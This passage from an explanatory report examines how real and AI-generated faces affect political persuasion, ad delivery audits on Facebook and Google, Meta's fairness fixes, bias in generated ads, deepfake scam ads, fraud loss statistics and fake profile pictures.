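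Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect in an experiment from early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation of drunkenness. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. The two politicians' leadership ratings were 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 after the false claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the false claim were also more likely to think the video was manipulated.

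Much of this gap may reflect the harm done by apologising. The apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk at work, and no group saw a politician who stayed silent, the comparison Schiff and colleagues used for video. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis supports this explanation, since participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points of the total difference of 1.22. Participants also knew nothing about these politicians beforehand and could not vote for them, so they had no loyalties or earlier impressions to weigh against the statement.

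Even after reading an apology, participants who watched a video of one of the two politicians gave an average rating of 4.09 when asked whether it was manipulated, where 4 meant "undecided". This is worrying because a liar may not need to create doubt about a real video if viewers are already unsure.

### What personal tailoring adds to a good general message

Tailoring has to beat the best single message, not just work. If every person saw whichever message suited them best, the gain would be

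gain = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

Tailoring messages to different audiences is most useful where people react very differently. Suppose message A moves one half of the voters by 4 points and the other half by 3, while message B moves them by 2 and 3.5. Showing everyone A gives an average of 3.5, and showing each half its more effective message gives 3.75, a gain of only 0.25. If A had no effect on the second half, the best single message would be B, with an average of 2.75, and tailoring would gain a full point.

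Tailoring written political arguments to the reader often doesn't make them more persuasive. Schiff and colleagues cite research in which persuasive information moved different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 3,700 Americans in which AI-written messages customised for the reader did no better than one generic argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly varied whether the AI received the participant's personal data. According to Particle News' *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*, this research, with about 77,000 people in Britain, found that personalisation added little and that messages full of factual claims worked best.

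By contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports two studies in which political advertisements matched to people's personality were more effective than untailored ones. All these results are compatible with a small advantage for tailoring, but not a large one. Real campaigns may also have smaller effects than those found in surveys that measure opinions minutes after a message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of covert messages changed people's views little.

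These findings may not carry over to faces. An argument persuades partly through its facts, and a fact that convinces one reader will often convince another. A face works through liking, familiarity or disgust, which may vary more from person to person. The picture ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, for example, depended partly on the viewer's psychology. Offence may vary even more, since a joke about the crucifixion can appal one voter and amuse another. If so, tailoring would be more valuable for faces than for text. But the weak results for self-morphs suggest that personalising a face does not necessarily make it persuasive.

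Apart from the older experiments that blended candidates' faces with voters' own, no political experiment appears to have made a different picture or video for each participant. Researchers could improve on the Dutch experiment without going that far, by making two deepfakes of the same politician, each designed to offend a different group, and randomly showing members of both groups one or the other. If tailoring matters, each deepfake should do more damage in its intended group, a pattern that general dislike of one video could not produce. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The ethics are harder, because fact-checks did not repair the politicians' reputations in the week-long experiment, and a researcher's explanation afterwards might not either.

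## Audits of which faces advertising systems show to whom

When a platform shows two pictures to different kinds of people, it spoils an advertiser's test, but auditors set out to measure that difference in who sees each picture. They care little whether anyone clicks.

### How outsiders test a closed system

Outsiders cannot inspect a platform's prediction model, but they can buy advertisements and see the audience totals that every advertiser receives. The totals for a single advertisement don't show why its audience is skewed. If 60% of the people who see it are men, the platform's software may have favoured men, but men may also have been online more that day, or rival advertisers may have bid more for women. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured the effect of competition by running the same advertisement on Facebook with daily budgets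 from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones, plausibly because advertisers compete harder for women and those with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them.

Auditors therefore buy advertisements in pairs that differ in one feature, such as the picture, but have the same target audience, budget and running time. Competition and browsing habits affect both equally, so a consistent difference between their audiences must come from how the platform treated that feature. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes this as the only known way to separate the algorithm's influence from the market's. Auditors compare the two audiences with each other, so neither has to be half men and half women. If one advertisement reaches 55% women and the other reaches 48%,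 the finding is the gap of seven percentage points.

Race is harder to measure than age or gender because Facebook does not report it to advertisers. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used public voter records from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They gave Facebook one list of white voters from Florida and Black voters from North Carolina, and another with the races reversed, then ran every advertisement once to each list. Facebook reports the state in which people saw an advertisement, so the researchers could infer viewers' race from their state.

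Suppose Facebook shows each copy of the ad 100 times. The first list produces 60 showings in Florida and the second produces 70 in North Carolina, all to white voters. That is 130 of 200 showings, so the audience is 65% white. Combining the two copies cancels out differences between the states, such as one having more active Facebook users.

Few states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, auditors have to guess it from names and addresses, and wrong guesses make differences look smaller than they are. In the simplest case, where guesses are right with probability *a* for both groups and the groups are equally large,

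measured gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

If 80% of guesses are right, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6, and an auditor with a small budget may mistake it for chance. Imana and colleagues propose a correction based on known error rates. In simulated audits, the correction revealed differences that did not show up in the raw figures.

### Pictures that people could not see

Ali and colleagues tested which part of an advertisement influences who sees it. They made one advertisement for a bodybuilding website and another for a cosmetics page, starting with versions that had no text and a blank picture. The audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding advertisement and 40% men for the cosmetics one, so even the link made some difference. Adding text and a headline changed little. After the researchers added pictures, the bodybuilding advertisement's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics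 advertisement's was over 90% women.

Facebook is unlikely to have learned this from early clicks, because the difference was there from the start. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates had not changed noticeably, so clicks are unlikely to explain the reversal either.

To test whether software was classifying the pictures, Ali and colleagues took five stereotypically interesting to men and five stereotypically interesting to women, and made them 98% transparent. On Facebook they looked like white squares, but the files still contained the image data. Facebook showed the "masculine" squares to audiences that were about 43% men, compared with 39% for the "feminine" ones. When the researchers targeted all American adults instead of a fixed list, the figures were about 58%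 and 44%. The visible originals produced similar results.

Viewers could not have reacted to a picture they could not see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified images automatically and used the result to choose an audience. It does not show what the software recognised, or whether a face alone would have been enough. The same researchers ran advertisements for 11 kinds of job, each with pictures of a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, and one picture without people. Audiences differed greatly by job. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached audiences that were over 90% men and over 70% white, while those for janitor jobs reached audiences that were over 65% women and over 75% Black. However, according to Kaplan and colleagues, it remained unclear whether the person in the picture had a separate effect.

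### Changing only the face

Kaplan and colleagues investigated that question in 2022. They first used 100 stock photographs, balanced by age, gender and race, in otherwise identical advertisements for a project-management career guide. Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and background, so the researchers repeated the test with their generated faces, which avoid most of these differences. All the advertisements in a campaign ran at the same time for 24 hours, and the researchers asked Facebook to optimise for clicks.

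| Pictures compared | Share of audience measured | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated adult faces, Black and white | Black | 81% | 50% |
| Stock photographs, Black and white people of all ages | Black | 73.8% | 56.3% |
| Generated faces in job advertisements, Black and white | Black | 66% | 56% |
| Stock photographs, children and adults | Women | 59.4% | 50.5% |
| Stock photographs, elderly people and adults | Aged 45 or over | 80.5% | 70.5% |

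The figures of 81% and 50% are for adult faces. Across all ages, a generated Black face raised the Black share of the audience by about 23 percentage points. The stock photographs raised it by about 25 points when the researchers showed them to a similar audience of younger adults. These results are close, so differences in background and clothing are unlikely to explain the effect. The researchers found similar trends in a further experiment that partly controlled for poverty, using the poverty rates of voters' postal districts.

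For job advertisements, Kaplan and colleagues placed generated adult faces on pictures of the workplace. Two of these advertisements, which ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, reached audiences that were 56% and 29% white, an unusually large difference. On average, changing the face from white to Black raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 percentage points, with a larger effect for women's faces (14 points) than for men's (7 points). They also cite research in which job advertisements that pictured minority workers attracted more interest from minority candidates. An employer who pictures only white men may therefore lose Black applicants both because fewer of them see the advertisement and because those who do are less interested.

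The gender results don't fit the apparent pattern of Facebook showing people faces like their own. In the stock-photograph campaign, women made up 50.5% of the audience for pictures of women and 53.2% of the audience for pictures of men. Men made up 57% of the audience for pictures of teenage women. A large part of the reason was that Facebook showed men over 55 many more pictures of younger women than of younger men. When the researchers excluded older users, the share of women was higher for pictures of women than for pictures of men, by about 8 percentage points with stock photographs and 14 with generated faces. The ads with generated faces ran only to people under 45, so the finding about older men comes only from the stock photographs.

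A system that predicts clicks will show people faces like their own only if such faces earn clicks, and it will show young women to older men if that earns more. Press reports had described this second pattern when Musical.ly, now TikTok, advertised in the United States with pictures of young women and Facebook showed them mostly to middle-aged men. In the job advertisements, though, the gender of the face made almost no difference on average (0.2 points). The workplace, the text or the kind of person interested in a job may have had more influence.

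These percentages come from one platform in the spring of 2022. Meta has since replaced much of the software that chooses advertisements, so the direction of the effects is more likely to hold today than their size.

### What Meta changed

Meta's first remedy was to remove information from its "Lookalike" tool, which finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers or staff. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook gave advertisers of housing, jobs and credit a version called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender and postal code. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools a list containing only women. The audience was 96.1% women for the ordinary tool's advertisement and 91.2% for the modified tool's. Other data, such as people's online activity, evidently revealed most of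 what Facebook had removed.

When the US housing department sued Facebook, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Meta settled with the government in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing and agreed to build a new system. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which demographic groups saw an advertisement, even when the advertiser had not targeted any group.

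The Variance Reduction System, as Meta calls it, adjusts delivery while an advertisement is running. It regularly estimates who has seen the advertisement, compares them with the people eligible to see it, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, gives January 2023 as the launch date for American housing advertisements and October 2023 for jobs and credit. For each advertisement,

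variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

Each group's share of the eligible audience is based on how many advertisements of any kind the group has recently seen. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, the settlement required a variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of them by gender and 81% by race. The U.S. Department of Justice said a court would oversee compliance through June 27, 2026.

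In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of advertisements, such as ones for a hair product, golf and university courses. They declared one advertisement in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, the variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15.

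This is good evidence that the system makes the audiences of different advertisements more alike, but weaker evidence that those audiences match the eligible one. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements with the system switched on. Those same advertisements would tend to look close to an estimate based on their own average.

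The correction also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both of the groups being compared saw the advertisement less. The settlement does not rule this out, because it measures balance by how many times an advertisement is shown rather than how many people see it. As Imana and colleagues point out, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

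The system had a much smaller effect on job and credit advertisements, to which Meta extended it voluntarily. The audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the advertisement was declared as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit advertisement. This comparison used only one product, but the result was consistent across three audiences.

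Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest how much a face could influence who sees an advertisement under these rules. Suppose the eligible audience lies midway between the audiences for a Black and a white face. Each audience would be about 15 points from the eligible audience with the generated adult faces, well over the 10% limit, but only about 5 points from it on average in the job advertisements. A housing advertisement could therefore meet the looser limit even if its face influenced who saw it. The system does not cover advertisements for shoes, holidays or face cream unless the advertiser declares them as one of the special categories.

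### Newer audits and rulings

European regulators have also examined Facebook's job advertisements. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and corrected this (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). On October 10, France's Defender of Rights called the system indirect discrimination based on sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to report what it would do, and Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options, according to LexisNexis. The tests behind the Dutch decision varied the job rather than the face, so they add evidence that Facebook shows different ads to different groups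 of people, but not that the person pictured still affects who sees an ad.

An audit of Google Search shows that the shares of men and women who see an advertisement can depend on the goal the advertiser sets for the campaign. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that wanted its advertisements for small-business support to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns with the same text, keywords and average daily budget. Google's software aimed for clicks in the first campaign and for visitors who went on to use the website in the second. Among people whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of showings in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second.

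These advertisements had no pictures, and the researchers could not isolate the cause. One possible cause is that men clicked more often, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. If the same thing happens with faces, advertisers who pay for clicks and advertisers who pay for sales could reach different people with the same picture, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only clicks.

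The agency then split its budget between separate campaigns for men and women. Men's share of showings in the click campaign fell to 52.2%, but reaching people cost more. Campaigns that also included people of unknown gender were cheaper, but left men's share almost unchanged at 54.7%. Advertisers of housing, jobs or credit in the United States cannot split campaigns this way on Facebook because Meta does not let them target by gender.

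### Bias in generated advertisements

Delivery systems can only show the pictures they receive, so if advertisers use AI to generate those pictures, the generator's tendencies determine which faces are available. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) compared people in existing advertisements with people in advertisements generated from short messages of the form "I should do this because of that". They tested three image generators and used software to estimate the race and gender of the people pictured.

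| Source of the advertisements | White | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Existing advertisements | 73% | 64% |
| FLUX | 56% | 59% |
| DALL·E 3 | 60% | 75% |
| AuraFlow | 70% | 84% |
| AuraFlow, with descriptions expanded by a language model | 43% | 62% |

The generators showed a smaller share of white people than the existing advertisements did, but two of them showed more men. Adding detail to the description cut AuraFlow's share of white people from 70% to 43%, more than switching to either of the other generators would have. It also cut the share of men from 84% to 62%, nearly as low as FLUX's. Advertisers can therefore correct much of this bias if someone checks for it. The percentages for individual topics are less reliable, because some seem to come from only a few pictures.

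Aghazadeh and Kovashka also tested whether AI models favour certain faces. They used OpenAI's software to make versions of an advertisement that differed only in the race or gender of the main person, then asked other models which version was more persuasive. With six racial groups and no preference, each group would win about 17% of the time. Versions showing white people won 27% of the time when GPT-4o judged the pictures, 22% with QwenVL and 18% with InternVL. One model's explanation for choosing a white woman over a Black woman was that the picture was more elegant. White people had no such advantage when models judged written descriptions instead. GPT-4o and InternVL chose women more often, while QwenVL chose men more often.

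Models made all of these judgements, so the results do not show that people find white faces more persuasive. The results would matter if an advertiser generated a hundred pictures and let a model choose which ten to run. Viewers could not click on the faces the model rejected, so the delivery system could not learn that some viewers preferred them.

The researchers also tried to tailor generated advertisements to particular countries. Existing generators often produced similar pictures whatever country they were given. The researchers' method added cultural symbols, such as the Eiffel Tower for France and dragons for China, and human judges thought its pictures represented the countries better. The judges did not rate how persuasive the pictures were, and a national symbol may not make people in that country feel that an advertisement is meant for them. The researchers themselves warn against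 exaggerating such symbols.

### How far apart viewers' advertisements are

A generator that favours men or white people gives everyone the same distorted selection, whereas a filter bubble requires different groups to see different selections. The audits show that this happens, and Kaplan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose an advertiser runs one ad with a Black face and one with a white face, and Facebook shows each 100 times. With the generated adult faces, Black viewers would see the Black face 81 times and the white face 50 times, so the Black face would make up 62% of what they saw (81 ÷ 131). For white viewers, it would make up 28% (19 ÷ 69).

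| Advertisement | Black viewers' showings with the Black face | White viewers' showings with the Black face |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting by face | 50% | 50% |
| Job advertisements, on average | 54% | 43% |
| Career guide, generated adult faces | 62% | 28% |

Even in the career-guide campaign, the sorting was far from complete, and both groups would see plenty of both faces. The job advertisements showed even less sorting.

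However, group averages can hide what happens to individuals. The figure of 62% could mean that every Black viewer sees a mixture, or that 62% of them see only the Black face and the rest see only the white one. The second is much closer to a filter bubble, but an auditor who receives only totals cannot distinguish them. The campaign with generated faces was also too short to show a lasting pattern, since it ran for one day and reached 27,192 people with 44,911 showings, an average of fewer than two each. A platform that collects data on someone for years and applies the same predictions to every advertiser's pictures might sort faces more consistently than this test suggests. It might also sort them less if different advertisers' choices cancel out.

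Kaplan and colleagues point out that Facebook users have no easy way to find out which advertisements they are missing, whereas a newspaper reader who wonders what other people see can buy a newspaper aimed at those people.

None of these audits measured whether sorting changes what people think, though it could plausibly have good or bad effects. A Black graduate who sees more Black professionals in job advertisements may feel more welcome to apply, and employers who want a more diverse workforce could choose pictures for this reason. A white viewer of the same campaign would see fewer Black professionals. The experiment with generated pictures of financial managers gives some reason to think that a lopsided selection can shift judgements, at least briefly, but its participants looked at hundreds of labelled pictures in a few minutes, while most people barely glance at an advertisement.

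To measure the effect on attitudes, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ordinary delivery and others to the same advertisements with faces chosen at random, then survey both groups about the people pictured after several weeks. Meta already withholds advertisements from random groups of users to measure their effect on sales, so it could probably run such a study. Outsiders would find it much harder because they receive only totals, which do not show which faces any one person saw.

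## Recorded uses: scams, fake accounts, borrowed faces and campaign videos

Auditors make their own advertisements and watch where a platform sends them. Journalists, police and consumer groups investigate cases in which someone has already used a face to sell something or deceive people. These cases show that a technique is in use and how it works, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because fakes that nobody notices are never recorded. They also seldom show whether the face itself persuaded the victims, since nobody tested the same story on them without it.

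### Scam advertisements and the people who click on them

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) examined advertisements for a supposed investment scheme called Quantum AI. The advertisements used doctored videos of public figures such as Boris Johnson, Elon Musk and Angelina Jolie. The scheme's promoters appear to have tailored the videos to different countries, using footage from broadcasters in Britain and Ireland and from media in six other European countries. Meta blocked many of the advertisements, but new ones kept appearing and drew thousands of views each. In online reviews, one person claimed to have lost hundreds of dollars and another all her savings.

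Reviews like these are hard to verify, though the pattern is familiar from other investment frauds. The tailoring was also crude, since it required only a news programme that people in each country might recognise, not data about individual viewers.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that included the company's own estimates of how many scam advertisements it shows, in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year. Meta had over three billion daily users at the time, so the average user would have seen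 four or five a day.

Dividing the revenue by the number of showings gives a price of about $1.30 per thousand. At that price, $1,000 taken from one victim pays for some 780,000 showings. A scam can therefore make money even if it fails with almost everyone who sees it, so scammers' continued spending on deepfakes doesn't prove that deepfakes persuade many people. The calculation combines two rough estimates, but the conclusion would hold even if the real price were ten times higher.

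Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the company had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

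None of these totals separates deepfakes from other scams. The closest category is scam advertisements that "present higher legal risk", which includes those that falsely claim to represent a public figure or a brand. Meta earned $3.5 billion from this category every six months, according to a document from November 2024. But many scammers presumably impersonate celebrities with ordinary photographs rather than deepfakes.

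According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to each user's interests. This follows from how the auction works, since a click raises the platform's estimate of the chance that the person will click on similar ones. Stone's published reply does not address this effect.

Meta's main countermeasure works through the same auction. Meta bans an advertiser only if its software calculates at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charges likely scammers more through what it calls a "penalty bid". Suppose a scammer bids $5 per click, the penalty halves the value of that bid, ad quality is zero, and a rival's advertisement is worth $0.07.

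| Viewer | Predicted click rate | Scam's value without penalty | Scam's value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never clicked on a scam | 1% | $0.05 | $0.025 |
| Has clicked once | 2% | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Clicks often | 4% | $0.20 | $0.10 |

With these invented numbers, the penalty protects the second viewer but not the third, for whom the scam still beats the rival. Such a penalty can reduce the total number of scam advertisements without protecting the people most likely to fall for them. Stone said that tests after the penalties began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. This is consistent with a fall in the total, but the tests he described don't show who still saw the scams.

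The 95% threshold lets advertisers with a score of 90% go on advertising at a higher price. If the software's scores are accurate, 90 of every 100 such advertisers are frauds, and banning all 100 would also remove ten honest businesses. Reasonable people could disagree about where to set the threshold, but 95% is lenient for a platform that collects the revenue while its users bear the losses.

How many scams people see depends heavily on enforcement. In 2024 a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue in about six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Changes in the tools for making fakes are unlikely to explain the fall and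 rise, because the tools did not get worse in late 2024 and then improve.

### What the loss figures count

American agencies publish fraud totals, but most of these do not distinguish cases that involved AI. The figures below come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which collect separate sets of complaints, so the figures overlap and should not be added together. The sources are the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and, for the last row, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

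| Losses reported in 2025 | Amount | Only cases linked to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime (FBI) | $20.9 billion | No |
| Scams that began on social media (FTC) | $2.1 billion | No |
| Investment scams that began on social media (FTC) | $1.1 billion | No |
| Romance scams that began on social media (FTC) | $298 million | No |
| AI-related crime (FBI) | $893 million | Yes |
| AI-related investment scams (FBI) | $632 million | Yes |

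AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the FBI's total and 4.3% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Investment scams are among the costliest crimes, at about $118,500 per complaint, and they account for 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. This difference alone could explain the higher average, so the higher average is not proof that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

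The AI category also covers much more than faces. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* mentions phishing emails, fake audio and video, and invented job applicants. The FBI thinks the category may understate the true total, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. It could also overstate the total, because someone who lost money to a scheme called Quantum AI might well mention AI in a complaint even if the scheme's advertisements hadn't used any.

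Older Americans lose a great deal to fraud, but apparently not a much larger share when AI is involved. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, people aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses. That is 39% of the AI total, compared with their 37% share of reported losses from all internet crime. These figures give little support to the common assumption that deepfakes mainly catch older people. This is a little surprising, because older participants in Kim and Kim's experiment were clearly worse at spotting generated portraits.

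Losses to social media scams reported to the FTC tripled from $261 million in 2020 to $789 million in 2021, before convincing deepfakes were easy to make. In 2025, when they were very easy to make, reported losses rose by about 10%, from $1.9 billion to $2.1 billion. The FTC took no reports during the 43-day government shutdown that autumn, and allowing for the gap would put the rise nearer 25%. Even so, most of the growth came before deepfakes could have been a major cause. AI may have replaced older methods of deception more than it has created new victims, though these totals are not enough to establish this.

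All these agencies rely on complaints, and few victims complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Total losses must therefore be considerably higher than the official figures. They are unlikely to be twenty times higher, because people who lose large sums are probably more likely to report them.

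Private companies publish more dramatic figures for deepfakes alone. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) traced a widely repeated figure of $3.7 billion in deepfake scam losses to Surfshark, which sells virtual private network subscriptions. It found that the figure covers January 2020 to June 2026, although it is often repeated as the loss for 2026 alone. Surfshark's own charts also contradict each other. An earlier chart put 2024 losses from scams on social media alone at $360 million, but a later one gave a smaller figure, $335 million, for scams of every origin. Surfshark adds up losses described in news reports, so its total rises when journalists cover deepfakes more, even if the number of scams stays the same.

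Meta's platforms account for a large part of the officially reported losses, whether or not AI was involved. Americans lost $794 million in 2025 to scams that began on Facebook, or 38% of the FTC's total for social media, according to Fortune (2026). Advertising matters most for shopping scams. More than 40% of people who lost money to a social media scam said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an advertisement, and most of these buyers said the goods never arrived.

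### Endorsements that nobody gave

In September 2026 The Guardian reported that the American blogger Emily Schuman, who has more than 500,000 Instagram followers, had found herself in at least three fabricated endorsements. SmarterArticles recounts the details. One advertisement, for a telehealth company called Gala, used a selfie she had taken in her car years earlier to show her holding a vial of a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine widely used for weight loss. She had never heard of Gala. Another advertisement showed her with darker hair, putting on foundation from the cosmetics brand Meroda. Pictures on TikTok showed her promoting a blood-testing company, Superpower. After she and her manager complained to Meta, the weight-loss advertisement stayed up for weeks, and the foundation advertisement was still circulating when The Guardian published its report.

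Schuman's followers saw the weight-loss advertisement first and sent her many questions about the sponsorship. Many seem to have taken the woman in the picture for Schuman but found it odd that she would endorse such a product. They knew her well enough to doubt the message even though they believed the face was hers. Strangers would lack that knowledge, but they would also have less reason to care what Schuman recommends.

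In the spring of 2025, fans sent the podcaster Arielle Lorre a TikTok video in which she seemed to answer interview questions about her skin and praise a product from a brand called Skaind. The Daily Dot's *Podcaster’s likeness used for skincare ads on TikTok without her consent* (2025) reports that she had not approved the video or tried the product. She complained that the advertisement "dilutes my brand and affects the trust I've been building". The video can harm her even if nobody buys the product, because her real endorsements lose value if fans can no longer tell which ones are hers.

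Both women found out because the fakes reached people who followed them. People are less likely to discover fakes of themselves that are shown only to those who don't recognise them, and someone with no following might never learn that her face was being used to sell face cream in another country. Known cases therefore overrepresent celebrities and influencers, who are also easier to copy because they have published so many pictures and recordings.

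It can be hard to establish who is responsible for a fake endorsement. Dazed describes videos on TikTok Shop, the app's built-in marketplace, in which the British influencer Molly-Mae Hague seemed to recommend a perfume called Nyla. Several sellers had used her likeness, and all refused to comment when the magazine asked if they knew the videos were AI-made. Some may have made the videos, and others may have copied a clip that appeared to be selling well. An advertisement for a company's product is therefore not proof that the company made the advertisement.

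One commenter told a seller, "You might be selling out 'all day' but is it really worth it". If the seller had really claimed to be selling out, that would be the closest any of these cases comes to evidence of an effect. It would still be weak evidence, because sellers say such things to create urgency, and the perfume may have been cheap or already popular. Measuring what Hague's face added would require comparing sales from her video with sales from the same script spoken by a stranger.

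### Sellers and sufferers who do not exist

When a scam uses an invented person, there are no fans to raise the alarm and no real person to complain that their face was used. *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, by the consumer organisation Which?, describes seven accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok that used what appeared to be synthetic identities. Each account showed an artisan who told a sad story about being unable to sell their handmade goods and asked the public for support. Which? reports that the accounts linked to websites with typical signs of a scam, including what looked like fake reviews. All but one of the websites were new.

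Investigators noticed that some of the artisans looked too perfect, "almost cartoonish", and that some accounts used different people in different videos. The change of people is the more useful clue because it will still work when the faces improve. Since some of the faces looked artificial, Which? may have caught only the careless sellers. In experiments, people missed most invented faces when researchers edited the pictures by hand, so a seller who took similar trouble would probably not have been among the seven.

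The face in these videos makes viewers feel sorry for a particular person. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, describes the same appeal in advertising for apps. TikTok posts use images of invented women in tears to promote AI companions, "wellness" services and trackers for people taking weight-loss drugs. The apps may do what they promise, but the woman's distress is fake, and a viewer might take it as evidence that real people have had the problem and that the app could help.

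Nobody has reported how many people bought something because of a synthetic image of a crying woman. Theories of persuasion give some reason to expect extra sales, but also a backlash from people who realise they felt sorry for a picture. An app company could easily measure the sales, but the backlash would be harder to measure.

### How many profile pictures are generated

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, estimate that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts on Twitter, now X, used a generated face, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. They searched for faces with the eyes in a particular position, then had people check the candidates. Older face generators such as StyleGAN put the eyes in nearly the same place in every face because they learned from photographs cropped to align the eyes.

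*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) ran a series of automated checks on 14,989,385 profile images from the same network and found 7,723 generated ones, a rate of 0.052%, or about one in 1,900. The two teams worked independently and used different methods, so it is reassuring that their results are similar. However, both counts are old, and making a convincing portrait has since become very easy. Yang and colleagues' method also cannot detect faces from diffusion models, which do not put the eyes in the same position in every image. The rate could be many times higher today. It could also vary a lot between networks. For example, a dating app may attract more fake profiles than a news discussion site.

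At these rates, 10,000 Twitter profiles from the period of the counts would have included about five generated faces. Someone with the average error rates from Kim and Kim's portrait study would have caught four of them, but would also have wrongly suspected more than 1,400 real people. Looking closely at faces is therefore a nearly useless way to find fake accounts when generated faces are this rare.

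Yang and colleagues collected 1,420 accounts with generated faces and found that people used them to run scams, send spam and amplify coordinated messages. In the larger count, accounts with generated faces tended to be newer than others and to have fewer followers and less engagement, and Twitter suspended them more often. Operators had created many of them in bulk shortly before the researchers collected the data.

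Most of these faces were probably used to make accounts look as if they belonged to real people, rather than to charm anyone. They helped many copies of one message seem to come from many different people. A generated face suits this purpose because an image search won't find it elsewhere, as it might a stolen photograph. The low engagement suggests that few people formed a relationship with the supposed owners, although a romance scammer needs only one or two who do.

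### A fraud in a friend's name

Romance and impersonation scammers deceive people through longer relationships. According to the FTC, nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it had begun on social media, and scammers often adjusted their story to the victim's profile. They do this tailoring by hand, and did so long before image generators existed. In 2022 Meta discovered a network of more than 100,000 accounts whose operators posed as American soldiers in war zones and sent millions of messages a week.

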